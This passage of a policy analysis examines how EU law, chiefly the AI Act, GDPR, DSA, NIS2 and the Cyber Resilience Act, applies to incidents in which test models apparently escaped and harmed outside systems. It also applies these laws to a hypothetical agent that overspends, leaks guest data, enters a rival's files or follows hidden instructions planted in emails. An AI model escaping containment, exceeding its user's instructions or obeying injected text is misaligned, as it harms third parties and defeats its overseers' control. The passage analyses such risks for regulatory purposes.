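The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which may be long before the model goes on sale.

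However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

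One way to reconcile these provisions is that a company owes nothing under the chapter on models if it never releases one, but if it does, it must be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. On this reading, the duties cover the testing period, but the Commission can enforce them only after release. That would be little help to an organisation harmed by a model a year before its launch.

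The dispute may matter less than it seems if the tested models were not new. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run is the same model. If OpenAI or Anthropic was testing an improved version of a model that customers already used, the Commission could treat that model as already on the market. The Commission would find that much harder to do with a model from a new training run.

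The objection lawyers have pressed most is the research exemption. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the tests out of the AI Office's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might answer that a test that reached real companies was no longer a laboratory test. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an agent that gets out by accident does not fit that definition well.

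A better argument for the Commission is that the exemption protects the test but does not suspend the company's other duties. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU and must manage the risks of those models, a duty that could cover how they develop the next version. People familiar with the matter seem to have meant something similar when they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, the lawyers' reading is more natural for a model unconnected to anything on the market. Article 2(8) also requires tests to comply with other EU law, such as the GDPR.

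### What the companies had to do

If the Act does apply, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, gives more detail on the duties in Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, and to keep checking throughout a model's life. According to Soares, signatories also commit to reassess the risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but it would be good evidence that a company had neglected Article 55.

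A systemic risk under the AI Act must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This helps explain why the Commission keeps asking where the incidents affected the EU. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups refer to attacks on European IT systems. If the companies' replies confirm this, the Commission's case becomes easier to make. If all the victims were elsewhere, it would have to argue that the same model could foreseeably have done similar damage in Europe.

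Timing is also a problem, because the companies disclosed their incidents before the power to fine began. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. Like *ne bis in idem*, this rule can cover large administrative fines. A fine would therefore be easier to defend if the Commission could show a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company never updated. An order to reduce a risk from now on does not raise this problem.

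The duty to report incidents may be easier to enforce, but it may not cover near misses. OpenAI told the AI Office about its July incident at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. A "serious incident" requires actual harm of certain kinds, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in the definition vague or undefined. If engineers stop an escaped model before it does any damage, the company may have nothing to report, even though a supervisor would want to know.

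Another incident, in May, involved the software repository RubyGems, and OpenAI did not report it. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that the Act required a report. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by stating in its template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

### Where the inquiry stands

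The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

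If it goes ahead, the procedure will follow a regulation that has been in force since 10 August. According to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), companies can see the file and comment in writing on preliminary findings. The regulation also governs how developers must give technical access to a model, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission may need them, because its own evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It can also draw on the Scientific Panel, which the Commission says held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models.

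It is less clear what a decision could achieve. The AI Office's strongest measures restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and a model still in testing is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit would like regulators to specify what they may demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such limits would address the tests themselves, but the Commission would have to win the argument about Article 2(8), because it would be regulating a laboratory.

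### An agent in a customer's hands

The AI Act clearly applies to a released product, but it requires little. Suppose a wedding planner in Ghent asks an agent to buy 40 chairs, and it buys 400 that the seller will not take back. The next day it emails a guest list, including the guests' allergies, to the wrong address. The planner is a deployer under the AI Act and the controller of the guest list under the GDPR.

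| Law | Who could act | The chairs | The guest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI Office if the agent is part of ChatGPT; national authority if a small firm built it on another company's model | No specific duty to prevent the mistake | No specific duty to prevent the leak |
| DSA | Commission, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Only as part of a large-scale risk, and only if the agent belongs to the designated search service | Same |
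| GDPR | Belgian authority for the planner; Irish DPC for OpenAI, or the small firm's lead authority | Nothing | Can examine security, order changes and impose fines |
| DMA | Commission | Nothing, unless a gatekeeper's own duties are involved | Same, though Google may suspend a certified agent on Android |
| Competition law | Commission and national authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI Act's bans do not cover either mistake, and the agent is not high-risk, so its maker did not have to test it for such errors before release. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess large-scale harms, but 360 unwanted chairs are too small a harm to count. If the same fault emptied thousands of bank accounts, the AI Office would have a much stronger case, and the incident could be reportable as "serious harm to property". For ChatGPT, the DSA might matter too, since the risks it covers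 include harm to the fundamental right to consumer protection.

The chair order is therefore mostly a matter for private law. National contract law determines whether the planner has to pay, and a court might well hold her to an order placed with her account and card, because the seller could not have known that she wanted only 40. Banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but it is unclear whether someone who lets an agent spend her money has authorised everything it buys. Consumers can usually cancel online purchases within 14 days, but the planner does not have that right because she is a trader.

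Consumer authorities could act if the agent's maker sold it to consumers with false promises, for instance that it always asks before paying. The new Product Liability Directive would not help with the chairs, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not wasted money. A hacked company could not claim under it either, since only natural persons can. Gori also raised with Soares a defence that lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He questioned whether an AI developer should only have to say that it did not want an incident to happen, or whether its actual precautions should count.

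The leak has a clearer supervisor. The planner must notify the Belgian data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put the guests at risk, which is hard to argue when it involves health data. If the agent's maker processes the list on her behalf, it must tell her promptly about any breach it discovers. The maker's lead authority can also ask whether the agent should have been able to send the list without her approval. But the GDPR protects only personal data. If the agent had leaked the planner's price list instead, no data protection authority would have a role, and she could only complain to the maker or sue it.

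### Where cybersecurity authorities come in

Now suppose the planner asks the agent to find out what her competitors charge, and it gets into a rival's private files. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish illegal access, but only if it is intentional. Neither the planner nor the developer intended it. If the planner had told the agent to break in, the police could treat it as her crime. Since she didn't, the rival would probably have to sue for damages under national law and prove that someone had been careless.

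Cybersecurity law relies on reports from the victim or the maker. Under the NIS2 Directive, companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing must report significant incidents to their national authority or emergency response team, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty generally covers medium-sized and large companies, so a rival wedding planner would not have to report. A cloud company might have to, even if the intruder was a model that a developer was testing, because the duty does not depend on who the attacker is. The directive predates the AI Office and has no specific procedure for passing such reports to it.

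The agent's maker may have to report security problems under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, including apps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. If criminals used hidden instructions in emails to make the planner's agent forward guest lists, the maker would probably have to warn the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it would probably have nothing to report if the agent had chosen the wrong address by itself. The Act's main security requirements, under which makers would have to design their products to resist such attacks, apply only from December 2027.

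ENISA cannot fine a developer, but it has expertise that the AI Office needs. It supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also testing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, alongside American and European models.

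### Which gaps remain, and what would close the dispute

If the lawyers are right about the law, there is a rule gap for incidents during testing, because the AI Act sets no duty for a model that has never been on the market. If the Commission is right, there is an enforcement gap, because the AI Office had rules but learned of at least one incident without receiving the report that the Act required. There is no competence gap over the models themselves, because only the AI Office can enforce the chapter that applies to them.

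The planner mainly faces a rule gap. No law requires the maker to test whether the agent buys the right number of chairs, and until December 2027 the cybersecurity rules mostly require reports. If a small firm sold her the agent, she may also face a competence gap, because Belgium has still not formally appointed the telecoms regulator meant to enforce the AI Act. The leaked guest list is an exception because the GDPR duty and the responsible authority are both clear, so the outcome depends on enforcement.

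The companies' replies could settle some of the factual disputes over testing, such as which training run each model came from, whether customers were already using a version of it, and whether the company had revised its risk assessment since August. Only the EU courts can settle the legal question of whether Article 2(8) protects a test that goes wrong, and that would require the Commission to take a decision and a company to challenge it. If the Commission instead closed the cases in return for binding commitments, the companies might become more careful, but the next developer could raise the same objection. For the planner, the most important ruling would be on whether an agent's purchase counts as her own, and that case could begin with an ordinary dispute over a bill.

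## Whether overlap causes the gaps, and what is proposed

Several authorities can act on almost any large assistant, yet some safety questions still go unanswered. Some scholars link the two, arguing that when many authorities share a field, each can leave a problem to the others. If this is the main cause of the gaps, the EU needs fewer authorities or better coordination between them. Reorganising the authorities will achieve much less if the cause is a missing rule or a shortage of staff.

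### The case against overlap

*The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2025) describes three tensions in how the EU enforces its digital laws. The first, and the only one about overlap, is that the EU wants uniform enforcement but has given parallel mandates to different authorities. The second is how to divide cases between Brussels and the member states. The GDPR's one-stop shop has led to delays and lets companies choose their regulator, while the DSA may give the Commission more work than it can manage. The third is that EU law relies increasingly on administrative authorities instead of courts, and the AI Act gives people fewer ways to challenge a breach themselves.

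De Gregorio and Vicinanza argue in *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* that if overlap leaves no single authority clearly accountable for a breach, the breach can fall "through the cracks" or receive an ineffective response. Coordination also takes the authorities time and money, and people who want to complain may not find the right authority.

Most of their examples, however, are of several authorities pursuing the same company. Italy's consumer authority penalised TikTok because its algorithm spread harmful content among minors, but the country's Digital Services Coordinator considered the matter its own responsibility. The shopping platform Temu faced a Commission case under the DSA, a joint action by consumer authorities and separate national cases. Such duplication is expensive and may lead to contradictory decisions, but these are not cases in which no authority acts.

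The study for the European Parliament has a similar limit. Graux and colleagues consider the risk of fragmentation "non-trivial" where authorities have concurrent powers without robust coordination. But most of their findings concern duplicated work for companies, such as separate impact assessments under the AI Act and the GDPR, rather than harms that escape supervision.

The AI Act's preamble contains the best example of overlap creating a gap. Under Recital 118, when a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, officials should presume that the company meets the AI Act's corresponding duties if it manages its risks under the DSA. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This spares companies duplicate work, but it depends on the quality of their DSA assessments, and none of X's published risk reports mentioned Grok. An official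 who relied on those reports would have assumed that the DSA had already dealt with Grok's risks. The recital is not binding, so the AI Office can still assess the model itself.

### What 56 authorities reported

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied a report on how the DSA interacts with other laws, has the most direct evidence. Commission officials surveyed 56 national, regional and local authorities in 25 member states. The table shows the answers relevant to overlap.

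| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often are you in conflict with another authority over who is competent? | Never 39%, rarely 38%, sometimes 21%, fairly often 2% |
| How often do people bring you complaints that belong elsewhere? | Rarely 34%, sometimes 45%, fairly often 14%, often 7% |
| Have you found provisions of the DSA and other EU laws that overlap or conflict? | Overlap: 28 authorities; conflict or contradiction: 6 |
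| What matters most for applying the rules correctly? (several answers possible) | Clearer information about users' rights 54%, coordination between authorities 46%, clearer indications of which law applies 43%, clearer identification of the competent authority 27%, fewer overlaps 23% |

Half of the authorities had noticed overlapping rules, but more than three quarters had rarely or never had a conflict over them. Nearly all (95%) exchanged information with other regulators, though only 46% had formal arrangements for cooperation. In a parallel survey of 21 online companies and business associations, 76% wanted fewer overlaps, compared with 23% of the authorities. Companies have more reason to object because they have to comply with every law that applies to them.

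The survey suggests that overlap is more of a problem for people who complain. Ireland's consumer authority had directed 523 helpline contacts to the data protection authority since 2023, and 40 to the Digital Services Coordinator. Civil society organisations noted that data protection and consumer authorities sometimes dismiss complaints because they think another law applies. A mother whose daughter talks to a companion app all night could easily have her complaint dismissed by both authorities and give up.

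The figures are weak evidence about AI assistants. The questions concerned the DSA, and only 16 of the 56 authorities counted AI among the fields most relevant to their work. Only one respondent raised the AI Act, noting that both it and the DSA cover manipulative design and that it was unclear who should police AI-driven cases. The European Commission collected the answers in 2025, before most national AI authorities existed. Eight of the responses came from Austria, and none came from Hungary or Poland.

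The question about conflicts is also flawed, because an authority that wrongly believes another is handling a case would report no conflict. The survey is therefore good evidence that authorities rarely fight over cases, but weak evidence that they never neglect one. An Estonian authority described something close to neglect when it noted that data protection was outside its remit and expressed concern about the data protection inspectorate's apparent inaction. Giving the inspectorate sole charge would not help, because the concern is that it does too little.

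### The case for several supervisors

de Hert and Hajduk (2024), in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, argue that overlap can improve enforcement. They draw on the legal scholar Colin Scott, who wrote in 2000 that the traditional idea of accountability, in which public bodies answer to ministers, parliament and the courts, no longer suited a state with many regulators. Scott described two variants of what he called extended accountability:

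- **Redundancy** means having overlapping mechanisms, some of which seem superfluous. If one regulator fails, another can prevent the whole system from failing.
- **Interdependence** means that powers, information and expertise are spread among several bodies, so each has to justify some of its actions to the others before it can act.

De Hert and Hajduk apply this to data protection authorities, which have too few resources to pursue every case. A competition or consumer authority can sometimes deal with the same conduct by other means. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an authority may work harder if it would look passive beside the others. They accept that redundancy does not guarantee better protection and may reduce coherence somewhat. Scott warned that useful redundancy is hard to tell from excess, and that companies or interest groups could gain control over part of the system.

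The cases against AI companies give the argument some support. Italy's competition authority ordered interim measures against Meta over WhatsApp more than five months before the Commission did. Berlin's data protection commissioner, unable to enforce the GDPR against DeepSeek, used a DSA notice to pressure Apple and Google. But having several supervisors does not ensure a result, as the slow investigations into Grok show.

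Some gaps result from attempts to avoid overlap. The court in Rome annulled the fine on OpenAI because it considered that Italy's authority no longer had jurisdiction, and Ireland may be unable to punish what happened before OpenAI had an office there. Under the AI Act, a national authority can ask the AI Office to look into ChatGPT, but it cannot take over the case if the Office declines.

The comparison of two products in the first test also suggests that overlap is not the main cause of the gaps. More of the five laws apply to ChatGPT than to the companion app, yet the app has the wider gaps. The comparison is not conclusive, because legislators deliberately spared small firms, but that decision explains the difference without overlap.

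### Missing authorities

A simpler explanation for some gaps is that the authority does not exist yet or has no powers. By June 2026, six member states had named neither of the two authorities the AI Act requires. In late November, Belgium, Austria and Croatia were still not ready to enforce the new ban on sexual images.

Denmark was also late in naming its national supervisor. On 6 August, four days after most of the Act's transparency rules began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that it still had not named one and that Danes had no national route for complaints. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half serve to apply the AI Act. He concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences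 in national rules do.

The same problem arose under the DSA, which required member states to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice because they had not appointed one or had not given it the necessary powers. De Gregorio and Vicinanza describe Spain's system as relatively centralised, because one authority is responsible for the DSA, audiovisual media and competition law. This avoids overlap between regulators, but it does little for the public while the authority lacks the powers to act.

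### Staff

The AI Office's AI safety unit was still small after the Office's powers over models began, with about 40 people in September, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Its staff have the technical knowledge to judge a developer's safety tests. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030.

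According to the same site, a team of 36 will probably act mainly on complaints instead of supervising companies systematically. Relying on complaints would be a particular weakness in enforcing the rules on models, because the AI Office's public complaints form does not cover them.

National authorities have similar difficulties. De Gregorio and Vicinanza cite the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which found that some data protection authorities lack the money and staff to enforce the GDPR effectively. De Hert and Hajduk point out that the EU wrote the GDPR but each member state decides its own authority's budget. These shortages weaken the case for redundancy, since an authority with no staff to spare cannot stand in for another.

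More staff would not close every gap, because if the lawyers are right about the exemption for testing, even an AI Office with 160 experts would have no rule under which to examine a model that has never been on the market. But staff shortages explain enforcement gaps better than overlap does. The AI Office alone supervises models, and it still learned of at least one incident without the report the Act required.

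### Political pressure

The United States has openly opposed the EU's digital laws. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, from entering the country. The US Justice Department has since applied to support X in court. Uuk writes that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the AI Act, has acknowledged American opposition to international AI regulation but promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules.

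It is hard to prove that such pressure changes a particular decision. The clearest sign is a Reuters report from September 2025 that the Commission had delayed a competition fine on Google while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days of the report, and has kept acting against American companies since then. Pressure seems to have affected the timing of enforcement more than whether it happens, though outsiders cannot know about cases that the Commission never opened.

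Political pressure also comes from within Europe, in two directions. Fears about competitiveness helped delay the rules for high-risk systems, leaving a gap in the rules that no supervisor can close. The New York Times found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Meanwhile, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like.

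Overlap is a secondary cause of the gaps. It confuses people who complain, and it can lead officials to rely too much on an assessment made under another law. The widest gaps have other causes, mainly missing rules, late appointments and small teams. The three main proposals are all better at solving problems between authorities than at supplying what the authorities lack.

### Coordination without a new structure

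The mildest remedy improves contact between authorities without changing their powers. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor proposed a "Digital Clearinghouse 2.0", a forum in which authorities would share information about current cases and agree on how to interpret the law. It had made a similar proposal in 2016. De Gregorio and Vicinanza suggest adding national forums that could give non-binding opinions when authorities disagree. The Netherlands already has a model for such forums.

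Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface makes a more specific proposal for ChatGPT. According to Uuk, she considers the main remaining gap institutional and wants the Commission's DSA officials and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared matrix of risks. This would have been useful with Grok, because the AI Office might have noticed that X's reports left the assistant out.

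The strongest objection is that such cooperation depends on goodwill. De Gregorio and Vicinanza add that deals between officials can escape scrutiny by the courts and the public, since there may be no formal decision to challenge. A forum also cannot remove legal barriers. If the AI Act prevents officials from using a document in a DSA case without the company's consent, more frequent meetings will not change that. Since almost all the surveyed authorities already exchange information, another forum might add little.

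Coordination has progressed slowly since these proposals. The DMA High Level Group has published its paper on AI, and the authorities have finished one of four planned sets of guidelines. The European Data Protection Supervisor believes that new legislation will eventually be necessary.

### One law on how authorities cooperate

De Gregorio and Vicinanza also consider a single EU law that would set out in advance which authority takes precedence, when it must consult others and who settles disputes. For example, a Digital Services Coordinator might have to consult the data protection authority whenever a case involved personal data, and that authority's opinion on the GDPR might be binding.

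The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity already bars cybersecurity authorities from fining a company for the same conduct that a data protection authority has fined. De Hert and Hajduk call this rule uncommon but sound, though they note that the directive does not set out how to tell whether the conduct is the same. A separate regulation, adopted in November 2025, sets common procedures and deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases from April 2027, but only for data protection authorities.

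The most serious difficulty is that legislators would have to rank the laws' aims before they knew the cases. A fixed rule would, for example, always favour either child safety or data protection when authorities disagreed about what a companion app should remember. A new body that issued binding decisions on these disputes could also face a constitutional challenge, because the Court of Justice's *Meroni* doctrine limits how far EU institutions can delegate discretionary powers to an agency.

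Legislators have not gone far in this direction. De Gregorio and Vicinanza call the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 a missed opportunity because they largely left out how authorities enforce the laws. In July 2026, the EDPB requested a legal basis for sharing information. Creating one would be a good first step, since it would remove a known barrier without ranking one law above another.

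### More power for the Commission

The most ambitious remedy is to centralise enforcement for the largest companies. De Gregorio and Vicinanza consider extending the DSA's model so that a central authority would also enforce the GDPR, consumer law and the AI Act against very large platforms, and perhaps against developers of the most capable models. One authority could then handle a whole case, and companies could no longer gain by choosing a country with a lenient regulator. People could still complain in their own country.

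The authors thought this was a long-term aim that faced serious legal and political obstacles, but legislators have gone further with it than with either of the other remedies. The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office exclusive competence over many assistants. The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act would give the Commission more powers over children's safety and consumer protection. These changes make the Office's capacity a more pressing concern, because its small technical teams now have to examine products as well as models.

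The strongest objection is that the Commission is a political body that negotiates trade with the United States while supervising American companies. Graux and colleagues doubted the AI Office's independence in 2025 because it has no legal personality or protected budget of its own. The amendment left the Office within the Commission. The problem is greater for data protection because the EU treaties require independent supervision, so the Commission could hardly take over GDPR enforcement.

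De Gregorio and Vicinanza are unsure whether the internal safeguards the Commission uses in competition cases are enough, and suggest a new independent body as an alternative. Such a body would better address the concern about politics, but it would raise the *Meroni* problem again.

Centralisation also removes some of the redundancy that de Hert and Hajduk value. The Commission now has a role under four of the five laws, so pressure on it could slow an AI Act case, a DSA case and a DMA case at once. A second opinion from another Commission department would then offer less protection than one from a separate authority.

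A small change could preserve part of the benefit. Under the GDPR, if the lead authority declines a case, the authority that raised it can act. The AI Act could likewise let a national authority act when the AI Office declines its request about an assistant. Companies would object that they might face 27 supervisors again, but that could happen only in cases the Office had declined. The change would not help with the companion app, whose supervisors are already national and in some countries still have to be appointed.
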